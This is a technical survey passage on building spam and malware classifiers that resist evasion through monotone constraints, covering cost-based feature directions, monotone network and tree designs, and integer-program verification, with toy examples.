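Sorting features this way relies on judgement throughout. Incer and colleagues say that removing an import is probably possible but might not be trivial, and Herzog and colleagues list removing malicious features without breaking the malware as an open problem. Malware may also contain features that do nothing, such as an unused import added as a distraction, and its author can remove those without affecting how it works. Incer and colleagues argue that retraining helps, because once attackers have removed these features, the new model learns from malware whose remaining features are harder to remove.

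### What accounts cost

For Twitter spam, Chen and colleagues based part of this judgement on prices. They collected 6,125 posts offering Twitter accounts for sale on an underground forum. Accounts with user names of at most four characters cost $1,598.09 on average, those with longer names $298.40, and those whose sellers gave no name length $147.62. Prices also rose with the number of followers, which sellers advertised in tiers from 500 to 250,000.

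Chen and colleagues make the score rise with a feature if higher values are more suspicious, or if the feature is expensive to lower but easy to raise. They reverse the direction in the opposite cases, such as follower count, because followers are expensive to gain. Short names are also expensive, so a longer name never lowers the score. An attacker can then use these two features to look more benign only by paying for more followers or a shorter name.

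The follower prices support this better than the name prices do. The large price difference is between names of four characters and names of five or more. A spammer can shorten a 12-character name to five characters for free, and the monotone direction allows this to lower the score. Chen and colleagues address this by also treating name length as a low-cost feature from five characters up, so stability limits the effect. A Boolean feature for names of at most four characters would match the prices more directly. Even the follower prices have a gap, because the smallest advertised tier is 500 followers. The study therefore doesn't show what the spammer with 95 followers in our toy ensemble would pay for five more.

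The averages also don't separate the effect of name length on price from the effects of other attributes, such as age or followers. Monotonicity in followers compares two accounts that differ only in followers, but someone who switches to a bought account changes all the features at once, including age and past tweets.

Whether a price deters an attacker depends on what the attack earns. A spammer who expects $5,000 from a campaign can afford the short name. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) models both the attacker's costs and gains, and reports that in some scenarios, training against attackers with a fixed budget was a poor defence against attackers who weigh cost against gain.

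Some of the directions are not based on the attacker's cost. Chen and colleagues make the score rise with the share of tweets that contain links because link-heavy accounts are more suspicious, but they also list that share as a low-cost feature. Under the rule of Incer and colleagues, this feature would be dropped because a spammer can raise or lower it.

### The attacker's edits as an order on programs

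Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, turn this reasoning into a theorem. Let M be the set of transformations available to the attacker, and write P ≤ᴍ P′ if the attacker can turn program P into program P′ using any number of them. Some pairs of programs are unordered because the attacker can't turn either into the other, and other pairs are ordered both ways.

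Let φ be the feature map, f the classifier's score and τ the threshold for a malicious verdict. Gimenez and colleagues call the detector robust if

for all P ≤ᴍ P′: f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ.

By the theorem, a detector is robust if φ and f are both monotone. Suppose the detector flags P and the attacker turns it into P′. Because φ is monotone, no feature of P′ is lower than the same feature of P. The score therefore stays at or above τ, since f is also monotone.

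The order also explains why Incer and colleagues dropped some features and merged others. If an attacker can rename a mutex and then change the name back, then P ≤ᴍ P′ and P′ ≤ᴍ P, so a monotone φ has to give both programs the same features, and the mutex name can't be one of them. An attacker can also swap a static import for a dynamic one and back, so they merged the two into a single feature that the swap doesn't change. Any robust detector, monotone or not, has to give both programs in such a pair the same verdict.

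Gimenez and colleagues also state a converse, that every robust detector is a monotone classifier applied to suitably processed features. That is, there are functions g and h such that f∘φ = (f∘h)∘(g∘φ) and f∘h is monotone. In the proof, g ranks feature lists by the detector's score, and h picks one feature list for each rank. The simplest choice is g = f. The processed feature is then the detector's score, and the monotone classifier returns it unchanged.

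This converse is of little practical use, because a designer must already have the robust detector to compute the processed feature. The decomposition also doesn't depend on robustness, since even an easily evaded detector has a score that can serve as g.

A more useful converse would say that g∘φ never decreases when the attacker edits a program. The proof assumes this for scores, but the definition of robustness covers only verdicts. With a threshold of 0, an attacker can lower a robust detector's score from 10 to 1 because the verdict stays the same. The claim holds if we replace the score with a verdict of 0 or 1, but then it just restates the definition.

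The converse therefore doesn't show that a monotone model can match the best robust detector on the same features. Suppose malware is most common among files with mid-range values of a feature that no attacker can change. A robust detector can flag only that range, but a model that is monotone in the feature can't. Incer and colleagues made their classifier monotone in every feature it used, so it may have lost some accuracy by constraining features that didn't need it.

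### Forty hand-picked features against EMBER

Gimenez and colleagues tested the theorem on Windows programs with two feature sets. The first has 40 hand-picked features that are hard to lower for an attacker without the malware's source code, such as someone who rents malware from its developer. These include the number of sections, the number of statically imported functions and signs of a removed signature. The second is EMBER, a standard collection of several thousand features.

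EMBER contains histograms, which break the theorem's condition on φ because adding bytes to a file can lower their values. If 50 of the 1,000 bytes in a file's readable strings are the letter x, x has a 5% share. An attacker who adds 1,000 bytes without an x cuts that share to 2.5%. Adding bytes never lowers a count. One of the 40 features is a section's total entropy, where entropy measures how unpredictable the bytes are. If "total" means the average per byte times the number of bytes, appending data never lowers it, while padding with zeros can lower the average.

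They trained each model on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 benign programs. They ran eight automated attacks, each limited to 60 seconds, on 200 malicious programs that the model had detected. The table shows the share of the 200 that the model still detected under every attack. It also shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen malicious program scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, which is 50% for random guessing.

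| Model | 40 features: AUC | 40 features: withstood attacks | EMBER: AUC | EMBER: withstood attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 81.0% |

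With the 40 features, the monotone network withstood every attack, as the theorem predicts. The ordinary network did too, and its AUC was about 21 points higher. Choosing the features carefully was enough to stop these eight attacks. The monotone network's proof also covers other attacks, as long as they cannot lower any of the 40 features. The only evidence for the ordinary network is the test, and zero evasions in 200 attempts is consistent with a true evasion rate of up to about 1.5%.

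On EMBER, the monotone network withstood the attacks on 143 of the 200 programs, while the ordinary network withstood them on 164. This is probably partly because a monotone classifier's malware score never falls when a feature's value rises, so an attack that lowers a histogram share can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, did well on both feature sets, and Gimenez and colleagues considered the forest on 40 features the best compromise.

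### Learning the safe directions from attacks

Picking features by hand takes an expert and discards most of the data. ERDALT, a method by Gimenez and colleagues, uses example attacks to learn which combinations of features an attacker can't lower. A linear layer computes these combinations as weighted sums of the features and passes them to a monotone network.

For each attack, the method records the perturbation vector φ(T(P)) − φ(P), the change in features when transformation T turns P into a new program. If an attacker replaces a call to the Windows function CreateFile with one to the equivalent CreateFileEx, the CreateFile count falls by 1 and the CreateFileEx count rises by 1. Neither count is safe on its own, but their sum doesn't change. Training penalises the linear layer whenever its output for a known perturbation vector is negative, which pushes it towards such sums and away from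 features that can't be made safe.

The detector is robust if there are finitely many possible perturbation vectors, the designer knows them all during training, and the linear layer's output for each vector has no negative values. Any sequence of edits changes the features by a sum of these vectors. Because the layer is linear, its output changes by the sum of its outputs for those vectors. No input to the monotone network can therefore fall, so the score can't fall either.

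These conditions are hard to meet. Training only penalises negative outputs, so the designer has to check afterwards that none remain. A fixed list of vectors suits counts but not histograms, because the effect of adding 1,000 bytes on a byte value's share depends on the file's size and contents. Side-effect features have the same problem when the same code affects different apps differently. An attacker may also use an edit that is missing from the training examples. Gimenez and colleagues therefore describe ERDALT as only empirically robust, not certifiably robust.

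With 1,033 attack examples on EMBER, ERDALT reached an AUC of 93.0% and withstood the attacks on 96.0% of programs. Removing either part lowered robustness. The linear layer without the monotone constraint had an AUC of 94.3% and withstood the attacks on 91.0% of programs, while the constraint without the layer gave the 87.4% and 71.5% in the table.

Gimenez and colleagues got better results with a simpler method. They trained an ordinary random forest on only the features that no attack example had lowered. It had an AUC of 95.2% and withstood every test attack. Neither result is strong evidence about unfamiliar attacks, because the examples and the test attacks appear to come from the same software package. Unfamiliar edits can defeat a hardened detector, as the *REPLICANT* attack did when a detector was hardened against only half of the attack's edits.

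### When one edit moves several features

Ratio features are a problem for the Twitter properties of Chen and colleagues. Suppose our spammer, with 40 followers and a 400-day-old account, has posted 100 tweets, 90 of them with links. The toy ensemble gives a score of 0.9. The spammer then posts 81 harmless tweets without links. The link ratio falls to 90/181, just under one half, and the score falls to −0.4. The ensemble is monotone in the link ratio, but an attacker can still evade it by only adding content, because tweets without links lower the ratio.

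Stability can cover this attack if the classifier uses few enough features. Chen and colleagues illustrate the property with a detector that uses only the number of followers and the link ratio. Their verifier found that for an account with 2,000 followers, changing the ratio from 0.9 to 0.223 moved the score by 1.31, more than the permitted 1. A spammer with 90 links in 100 tweets could make that change by posting 304 tweets without links. Those tweets change no other feature the detector uses, so the property describes the edit exactly.

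The full detector has 15 features, and the same tweets change many of them. The number of tweets rises, and the daily average usually does too. The ratio of tweets with unique links falls, and so do the two mention ratios if any earlier tweets mention other users. Those changes involve more features than the high-confidence and redundancy checks cover. If six low-cost features change, stability allows the score to move by up to 48 points.

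The tweets also change a feature that measures how similar an account's tweets are to each other. Chen and colleagues do not list this feature as low-cost, so the stability property does not limit its effect. The small neighbourhood property limits its effect only when every feature changes by at most a tenth of a standard deviation.

Followers raise a different problem because the detector also uses the number of accounts followed and the ratio of that number to the number of followers. Monotonicity in followers compares two inputs that agree on everything else, including the ratio. But real accounts that follow the same number of people and have the same ratio also have the same number of followers, so on its own the property never compares two real accounts with different numbers of followers unless both follow nobody.

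Suppose the toy ensemble has a third tree that returns −1.2 when the ratio is at least 20 and 0 otherwise. A model could learn such a rule from new legitimate users, who follow many accounts before anyone follows them. Our spammer follows 400 accounts and has 40 followers, a ratio of 10. If the spammer follows another 400 accounts, the ratio reaches 20 and the score falls from 0.9 to −0.3. Losing 20 followers has the same effect. The ensemble is still monotone in both count features, so it would pass a check of the directions Chen and colleagues specify for them, even though those directions are meant to keep a spammer from lowering the score by following more accounts or losing followers.

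The designer can fix this by also requiring that a higher ratio never lowers the score, a direction that Chen and colleagues leave unspecified. Losing followers then lowers one feature and raises another, and neither change can lower the score. Changing the features one at a time passes through a combination that no real account can have, but the argument still works because the property holds for every input. Following more people is harder to cover because it also affects two features that measure how the number of followed accounts varies from day to day, and these have no natural direction.

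Features of Windows files also depend on one another. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) uses 2,381 strongly dependent features and argues that changing them independently produces feature lists that no longer resemble real programs. Its method sorts them into groups of about 50 correlated features and changes whole groups at a time. If a guarantee covers every input, including unrealistic lists only reduces accuracy somewhat, but leaving real edits out of the property exposes the classifier to attack.

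The designer could replace the link ratio with a count of tweets that contain links, which new tweets can never lower. But a legitimate news account that has posted thousands of links would then look more suspicious than a spammer who has posted 90.

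## Building classifiers that are monotone by construction

After choosing features and directions, the defender needs to train a model whose score never moves the wrong way. Training can penalise violations, but usually only at sample points, so Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, warn that monotonicity may fail on inputs unlike the training data. The methods below instead restrict the form of the model so that training can only produce monotone models. Each restriction also rules out some functions that the model could otherwise have learned.

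Assume for now that the score should rise with every feature. If it should fall as a feature increases, as with a follower count, the designer first multiplies that feature by −1.

### Linear models with non-negative weights

A linear model with no negative weights is monotone. The simplest way to train one is to reset every negative weight to zero after each training step.

*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) explains how a model with non-negative weights treats evidence that an input is benign. If the features are also non-negative, the weighted sum is at least 0, so the constant b that the model adds to it must be negative or the model would flag everything. The model then flags an input when the weighted sum reaches |b|. Features typical of benign inputs get weights near zero and affect the model only by influencing b during training.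 The good word attack of Lowd and Meek therefore fails, because no word has a negative weight.

Non-negative weights prevent legitimate senders, as well as spammers, from lowering their scores with innocuous words. Suppose a filter flags messages that score at least 1 and gives "pills" a weight of 1.5. An unconstrained filter could give "prescription" and "appointment" weights of −0.4 each, so a pharmacist's message with all three words would score 0.7 and pass. With non-negative weights, the message scores at least 1.5 and is flagged, as a pill advertisement would be.

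Linear models also can't express some monotone rules. Suppose an account is spam only if it posts at least 10 links and at least 10 mentions a day. An account with 30 links and no mentions is legitimate, and so is one with 30 mentions and no links. An account with 15 of each is spam, but its linear score is the average of the other two, so a linear model that classifies those two correctly must misclassify this one. *Monotone Classification with Relative Approximations* (Tao, 2025) includes a similar set of points that a monotone rule can separate but a linear one can't.

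### Neural networks with non-negative weights

A neural network is monotone if all its weights are non-negative and its activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum, never decreases. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) proves this layer by layer. Suppose x ≤ x′ in every feature. If no output of one layer is lower for x′ than for x, then no weighted sum in the next layer is lower either, because the weights are non-negative. The activation function preserves this order, so the final score is not lower for x′ either. The biases can have any sign.

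The restriction to non-negative weights has to cover every layer. Fleshman and colleagues state it only for the final layer, whose inputs and weights must be non-negative, though their implementation constrains every layer. Restricting only the final layer isn't enough, because a hidden unit such as max(0, 1 − x) is never negative but still falls as x rises.

*Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) tests penalising negative weights instead of forbidding them. The best network trained this way did worse than the strictly constrained one on every measure, including accuracy. One possible reason is that a later layer can multiply a small negative weight by a large positive one.

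The activation function determines how much the network can represent. The usual choice, ReLU, is max(0, z), which is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function, and so does applying ReLU to a convex function, because ReLU is convex and non-decreasing. Sartor and colleagues conclude that a ReLU network with non-negative weights can only produce a convex score.

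Suppose the right score for an account is −1 at no links a day, rises to +1 at 10 links and stays at +1 from there on. If a network's score is convex in the number of links, its score at 10 links is at most the average of its scores at 0 and 20. If its scores at 0 and 10 links are right, its score at 20 must therefore be at least +3. If each of the three scores is instead off by at most e, then 1 − e ≤ ((−1 + e) + (1 + e))/2 = e, so e is at least 0.5 however many layers or units the network has.

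A wrong score can still give the right verdict. With one feature, a convex score can cross zero at any threshold. With two numeric features, convexity limits the verdicts too, because the inputs that score below 0 form a convex region. The point halfway between two benign inputs is therefore also benign, so a convex score cannot reproduce the verdicts of the rule about 10 links and 10 mentions either.

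Features that are only 0 or 1 don't have this problem. For example, the score max(0, a + b − 1) + max(0, c) − 0.5 has only non-negative weights and gives exactly the verdicts of the rule "malicious if A and B are both present, or if C is". Any monotone rule on yes-or-no features can be written this way, with one unit for each combination that is enough for a malicious verdict, although there may be very many combinations. Kouzemtchenko describes the strictly constrained network as equivalent to a monotone Boolean function. Such a network can't represent rules of the form "A and B and not C", which an attacker defeats by adding C.

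*On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) proves a further limit on these networks. None of them, however deep, can closely approximate the maximum of two inputs. A classifier needs that maximum when two features are largely duplicate evidence, so that either one justifies a score of 1 and both together still justify only 1. In these networks, raising one feature has at least as much effect when the other features are higher, so the scores for "both" and "neither" must add up to at least as much as the two scores for one feature alone. The correct sums are 1 + 0 and 1 + 1, so at least one of the four scores is off by 0.25 or more.

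### Networks that can level off

An older way to avoid convexity is to use bounded activation functions such as the sigmoid, which flatten out at both ends. Sartor and colleagues say these make training harder, because a unit on a flat part of its curve provides almost no information about how to change its weights.

Min-max networks, which Joseph Sill introduced in 1997, combine linear functions with non-negative weights by taking maxima and minima. Both operations preserve order, so the result is monotone. *Neural Likelihoods via Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2018) explains that the maximum models the convex part of a function and the minimum the concave part. For example, the suspicion curve above is the minimum of x/5 − 1 and 1, where x is the number of links a day. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) states that these networks can approximate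 any monotone function of several variables, but were hard to train until a smooth version appeared in 2024.

Sartor and colleagues remove the limit while keeping ReLU, by making the weights non-positive. A layer with non-positive weights reverses the order of its inputs, and a second one restores it, so a network with an even number of such layers is monotone. For the suspicion curve, two layers are enough:

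F(x) = 1 − 2·max(0, 1 − x/10).

This is −1 at no links and +1 at 10 or more. Sartor and colleagues prove that four layers with non-positive weights and ReLU activations can approximate any monotone function.

Such networks can be hard to start training. If the features are positive and the biases are zero, every weighted sum in the first layer is negative, so every ReLU outputs 0 and the weights get no gradient. Sartor and colleagues therefore also propose a layer whose weights can have either sign. It multiplies positive weights by ReLU(x) and negative weights by ReLU(−x). As x rises, ReLU(x) never falls and ReLU(−x) never rises. Multiplying ReLU(−x) by a negative weight reverses its direction, so neither part of the sum can fall.

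They tested this design on five public datasets, none of them from security. It matched or beat the other monotone models on all five, mostly by small margins. On COMPAS, a set of criminal justice records, it was 69.5% accurate, against 69.3% for a plain non-negative network with sigmoid units. The largest accuracy gap between the two was on heart disease, 94% against 89%. The older, plain network may therefore be good enough for many tasks.

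Two designs from 2026 also remove the limit. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) builds on a kind of network that learns a separate curve for each connection between units. The design passes the numbers that define each curve through an exponential function in a way that allows only rising curves, so ordinary training works without a correction step. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses maxima and minima again. Each branch of its network takes the maximum of several sums with non-negative weights and passes the result through a small monotone network. The output is the minimum over all branches. One branch takes the maximum of the raw inputs, a function that non-negative ReLU networks can't approximate.

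### Boosted trees with ordered branches

For trees, the designer constrains the values in the leaves. When a tree splits on a monotone feature, the branch for higher feature values must not get a lower value than the other branch. XGBoost enforces this order at each split, as Chen and colleagues describe, but that alone is not enough because later splits can undo it.

Suppose a tree first splits accounts by whether at least half of their tweets contain links, and gives the branch with few links a value of 0.3 and the branch with many links 0.6. It then splits the first branch by followers, giving accounts with few followers 0.7, and the second by age, giving accounts at least 30 days old 0.5. An old account with few followers scores 0.7 with few links and 0.5 with many, so adding links lowers its score.

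Incer and colleagues explain that XGBoost prevents this by keeping a lower and an upper bound on the values in each branch and passing both down to every later split. A simple choice for the new bound is the midpoint of the two branch values, here 0.45. Every leaf value is then at most 0.45 under the branch with few links and at least 0.45 under the other branch.

Such a tree can be proved monotone by comparing two accounts that differ only in their share of tweets with links. Splits on other features send both accounts the same way, so they can separate only at a split on the link share. If they never separate, they end in the same leaf and get the same score. If they do, the account with the lower share ends in a leaf with a value no higher than the bound set at that split, and the other account ends in a leaf with a value no lower than the bound.

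*A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) shows that midpoints are stricter than necessary. The table below applies the paper's example to a depth-2 tree that splits both branches by age. All the values come from the paper except 0.1, which is added here.

| Leaf | Best value for the data | Midpoint bound | One updated bound per leaf | Exact bounds |
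|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few links, under 30 days | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Few links, 30 days or more | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Many links, under 30 days | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Many links, 30 days or more | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The best values are already monotone in links, since 0.7 is below 0.8 and 0.1 is below 0.5, but the midpoint rule still lowers 0.7 to 0.45. Auguste and colleagues' faster method caps the whole branch with few links at 0.5, the lowest value in the other branch. Their slower method finds which leaves an account can move between by changing its links, so it caps the young accounts at 0.8.

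They compared their methods with LightGBM, another popular boosting program, which used midpoints at the time. The best combination reduced the loss, a measure of prediction error, by up to 1% early in training and about 0.1% at its best point. It also penalised monotone splits near the top of a tree, because a constraint there restricts every leaf below it.

*Prediction Rule Reshaping* (2018) instead grows an ordinary tree, then changes its leaf values until they are in the right order for every pair of leaves that an input can move between when one feature changes. *DISSOLVR* (2026) describes a similar adjustment in CatBoost, a boosting program whose trees apply the same test across each level.

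Trees don't have the convexity problem. For example, a monotone depth-2 tree can return +1 for accounts with at least 10 links and 10 mentions a day and −1 for all others. The practical losses come from the training procedure. XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints* warns that the constraints can eliminate every candidate split at a node, which leaves the tree shallower than necessary.

### A monotone sum can contain a non-monotone tree

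If every tree in an ensemble is monotone, the sum is too, because adding non-negative changes gives a non-negative change. The converse is false, as two trees show:

- Tree A returns 2 if at least half of an account's tweets contain links, and 0 otherwise.
- Tree B returns 0.8 for accounts younger than 30 days. For older accounts it returns −0.5 if at least half of the tweets contain links, and 0 otherwise.

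Tree B is not monotone, because more links lower its value for an old account. But when the trees are added together, more links raise a young account's score from 0.8 to 2.8 and an old account's from 0 to 1.5. The ensemble is therefore monotone in links, so constraining each tree to be monotone is sufficient for a monotone ensemble but not necessary.

Boosting often produces trees like B. The first tree scores accounts with many links as likely spam, and the next reduces the effect of links for older accounts, some of which belong to news sites. Per-tree constraints prevent this correction because each new tree can only increase the effect of links or leave it unchanged, so an early overestimate is permanent. A single monotone tree of depth 2 could represent the same sum, but boosting doesn't revise tree A. A trainer that checks the whole ensemble instead of each tree could keep B.

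### Integrating a positive function

A function of one variable rises everywhere if its slope is always positive. Wehenkel and Louppe (2019), in *Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, use this to avoid constraints on weights altogether. Their network f outputs the slope, and the score is its integral:

F(x) = ∫₀ˣ f(t) dt + β.

The last step of f adds 1 to an activation function that is always above −1, so f is always positive, whatever the signs of its weights. If x < x′, then F(x′) − F(x) is the integral of f from x to x′, which is positive. Any smooth increasing function is the integral of its slope, and an ordinary network can approximate that slope, so the construction loses almost no expressiveness for a single feature.

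The proof covers the exact integral, but the program estimates it from the slope at a limited number of points, which move as x changes. With three points, the rule Wehenkel and Louppe use evaluates the slope at 0, x/2 and x with weights of 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6. If the slope is 0.06 everywhere except for a narrow spike of height 6 at t = 1, the estimate is 1.05 at x = 1, where one point hits the spike, and 0.07 at x = 1.2, where all three miss it. The computed score falls while the exact one rises. More points reduce such errors, and Wehenkel and Louppe note that the number needed grows with how sharply f can change. A guarantee for the deployed program would have to cover this estimate.

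To handle several monotone features, Chen and colleagues add up one such network for each, with positive weights. If each network receives no monotone feature except its own, the sum is monotone in all of them, but the monotone features can't interact with each other. For example, if links and account age were both monotone features, more links would raise the score by the same amount for a new account as for an old one. Giving one network another's monotone feature would allow the interaction, but the score could then fall when that feature rises.

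### Constraining only some features

Partial monotonicity constrains some features and leaves the rest free. In a linear model, the designer restricts only the weights of the constrained features. In XGBoost, each feature gets a setting of 1 for increasing, −1 for decreasing or 0 for no constraint. In a network that integrates its slope, f and β can depend on the free features in any way, because the integral runs only over the monotone feature.

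In a layered network, *Data-driven particle dynamics* (2025) replaces each first-layer weight w with |w| if its feature may only raise the score and with −|w| if it may only lower it, and leaves w unchanged for free features. All later layers have non-negative weights. With ReLU units, the score is then convex in the free features too, so it can be high at both extremes of a free feature's range but not only in the middle. *Data-Driven Cohesive Zone Modeling within the Generalized Standard Materials Framework* (2026) avoids this by passing the free inputs through their own unrestricted layers before they join the monotone part. When the free inputs are fixed, the outputs of these layers are constant, so the score is still monotone in the other features.

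Constraining too many features can lower the detection rate. The non-negative linear model of Chen and colleagues caught 70.1% of Twitter spam accounts, 16.6 percentage points less than monotone boosted trees at a similar false positive rate. They describe all of its weights as non-negative but had specified directions for only six of the 15 features, so part of the gap may come from constraining the other nine unnecessarily. The rest probably comes from the limits of linear models.

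A free feature has no protection, however, so free features are safest where attackers can't change them at all.

Monotone constraints also control only the direction of a feature's effect, not the level of the score. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Kumar (2026) trained models to predict where earthquakes make the ground slide sideways. With monotone constraints, XGBoost never predicted less risk for stronger shaking, but it still predicted sliding at some sites with groundwater more than 5 metres deep, which violates Kumar's rules. A spam detector that is monotone in links and age may still pass a day-old account that posts only links. If the detector is monotone in every feature, the designer can check for this with one test, by setting all the other features to their least suspicious values and checking whether the score is still at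 least 0.

### Errors that no monotone classifier can avoid

Monotonicity makes some errors unavoidable, however flexible the model is. Let m be a malicious input and b a benign one that has at least m's value in every feature. For any monotone classifier, F(m) ≤ F(b), so if it flags m (F(m) ≥ 0), it also flags b. It therefore gets at least one of the two wrong.

Such conflicts also determine the minimum number of errors a monotone classifier can make on a dataset. If k is the largest number of conflicting pairs that share no inputs, every monotone classifier makes at least k errors, because it must mislabel at least one input in each pair. By König's theorem on matchings, removing some k inputs eliminates every conflict. A classifier that flags exactly the inputs whose feature values are all at least those of some remaining malicious input is monotone and labels every remaining input correctly,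 so it makes at most k errors. Tao calls this minimum the optimal monotone error and notes that, once all the labels are known, a computer can find in reasonable time a classifier that achieves it.

Take five accounts and two features that both raise the score:

| Account | Share of tweets with links | Tweets a day |
|---|---|---|
| Spammer 1 | 60% | 10 |
| Spammer 2 | 30% | 40 |
| News site | 90% | 50 |
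| Blogger | 70% | 12 |
| Private user | 10% | 5 |

The news site conflicts with both spammers, and the blogger conflicts with spammer 1. The conflict between the news site and spammer 2 shares no accounts with the one between the blogger and spammer 1, so every monotone classifier makes at least two errors on these five accounts. It can catch both spammers and flag two legitimate accounts, or flag nobody and miss both spammers. If no false alarms are allowed, a monotone classifier can catch only malicious inputs that conflict with no benign input. Both spammers conflict with the news site, so it would catch neither. An unconstrained tree could label all five accounts correctly.

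A classifier that flags spammer 1 and passes the blogger is open to attack, because spammer 1 can evade it by raising the share of tweets with links to 70% and posting two more tweets a day. If attackers can make every change that separates a malicious input m from a benign input b, no classifier can both label the two correctly and resist those changes. If attackers can't make one of the changes, leaving that feature free removes the conflict, because partial monotonicity only constrains how the classifier ranks inputs that have the same values for all free features.

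Conflicts become rarer as features are added, because a single feature in which the malicious input is higher rules out a conflict. That may be one reason why constraints lowered XGBoost's accuracy from 82.5% to 69.3% on Kumar's earthquake data, which have only four features. With the roughly 100,000 yes-or-no features that Incer and colleagues kept, a benign program would need every feature of a malicious one to conflict with it. A training set without conflicts still doesn't guarantee good detection on new files, because the model may misclassify combinations of features it has never seen.

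## Checking a property over all inputs

The constructions above guarantee monotonicity before training starts, but they work only for that property. Chen and colleagues wanted one method for all five of their properties. They train a model that may break a property, check it with a verifier, and use any counterexample to correct the model. The check has to cover every possible account, even though a feature such as the share of tweets with links can take infinitely many values.

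### Why a finite search is enough

As in the toy ensemble, all accounts in the same box get the same score, so the verifier can replace an account with its list of yes-or-no answers to the ensemble's tests, such as "link share below 0.5". This also works for the logic ensembles that Chen and colleagues train, which add up the values of all if-then rules whose conditions an input meets. Writing one rule per leaf turns any tree into such a model.

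Some lists of answers are impossible, because an account with a link share below 0.5 also has a link share below 0.8. In an example from Naik and colleagues, two features have two thresholds each. The four tests have 16 combinations of answers, but only nine can occur, because each feature has three possible patterns. A feature with m thresholds has m + 1 possible patterns, and multiplying these counts across features can give the ten-tree Twitter detector about 10²⁰ boxes.

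### The integer program

Chen and colleagues avoid listing boxes by writing the question as a 0/1 integer linear program, a set of linear inequalities over variables that can only be 0 or 1. Gurobi, a commercial solver, then either finds values that satisfy every inequality or proves that none exist.

For each test, the program has a variable p that is 1 if the feature is below the threshold and 0 otherwise. For each rule, it has a variable l that is 1 if the input meets all of the rule's conditions and 0 otherwise. The score is the sum of lₖRₖ, where Rₖ is the value of rule k. For a rule with two conditions a and b, the standard inequalities l ≤ a, l ≤ b and l ≥ a + b − 1 force l to be 1 exactly when a and b are both 1. If a rule requires a test to be false, 1 − p replaces p.

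Ordering constraints exclude lists of test results that no input can produce. If two tests concern the same feature and the first has the lower threshold, then p₁ ≤ p₂. Chen and colleagues also merge tests that always agree, such as "below 0.2" and "below 0.3" for a count, which are both true only when the count is zero. For features that are never negative, they fix tests such as "below 0" at 0 (false).

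All five properties compare two inputs, so the program contains a second copy of every variable, p′ and l′, for the changed input x′. The ten-tree detector has at most 310 tests and 320 leaves, so the two copies need at most 1,260 variables. The last inequalities restrict which features may differ between x and x′ and require the scores to break the property. Any solution gives a counterexample, because the test answers for each feature define an interval from which the verifier can pick a value. If the program has no solution, no pair of inputs breaks the property.

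For monotonicity in feature j, x and x′ must agree on every test of the other features, and xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ. If x′ⱼ is below a threshold, so is xⱼ, which gives p′ ≤ p for every test on feature j. Conversely, any two possible patterns with p′ ≤ p come from some pair of values with xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ, so these inequalities express the definition exactly. A pair violates monotonicity if F(x) > F(x′).

The paper by Chen and colleagues describes this step backwards, with at least one more test true for the larger input. The mistake is probably only in the text, because a reversed check would have made the verifier reject the monotone XGBoost models that it passed.

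### A complete example with two trees

Take two trees that score Twitter accounts:

- Tree A returns 2 if at least half of an account's tweets contain links, and 0 otherwise.
- Tree B returns 0.8 for accounts younger than 30 days. For older accounts it returns −0.5 if at least 80% of tweets contain links, and 0 otherwise.

The program needs three tests: p₁ for a link share below 0.5, p₂ for a link share below 0.8, and p₃ for an age below 30 days. The ordering constraint is p₁ ≤ p₂. Three rules have values other than 0. Tree A adds 2 when p₁ = 0, and tree B adds 0.8 when p₃ = 1. Let l be the variable for the remaining rule, which adds −0.5 when p₂ and p₃ are both 0. The score is then

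F(x) = 2(1 − p₁) + 0.8p₃ − 0.5l.

Is the ensemble monotone in the link share? The age test must give the same answer for both accounts, so p₃′ = p₃. The link tests must satisfy p₁′ ≤ p₁ and p₂′ ≤ p₂. The violation F(x) > F(x′) simplifies to

0.5(l′ − l) − 2(p₁ − p₁′) > 0.

The first term is at most 0.5, and the second subtracts 2 if p₁ and p₁′ differ, so p₁ = p₁′. The first term must then be positive, which requires l′ = 1 and l = 0. Because l′ = 1, both p₂′ and p₃′ are 0, so both accounts are at least 30 days old. Then l = 0 requires p₂ = 1. The ordering constraint and p₂′ = 0 give p₁′ = 0, so p₁ = 0.

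The program therefore has exactly one solution. In it, x is an account at least 30 days old with a link share between 0.5 and 0.8, and x′ is the same account with a share of at least 0.8. For example, raising the share from 0.6 to 0.9 on a 400-day-old account lowers the score from 2 to 1.5, so the ensemble isn't monotone, although this violation doesn't change the label.

Without the ordering constraint, the solver could also set p₁′ = 1 and p₂′ = 0, which describes an account whose link share is both below 0.5 and at least 0.8. The score would appear to fall from 0 to −0.5, a label change that no real account can produce.

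If tree B's link threshold is lowered from 80% to 50%, the two link tests become the same test, so p₂ = p₁ and p₂′ = p₁′. A violation still requires p₁ = p₁′, p₂ = 1 and p₂′ = 0, and these conditions now contradict each other. The program therefore has no solution, which proves that the new ensemble is monotone in the link share for every account.

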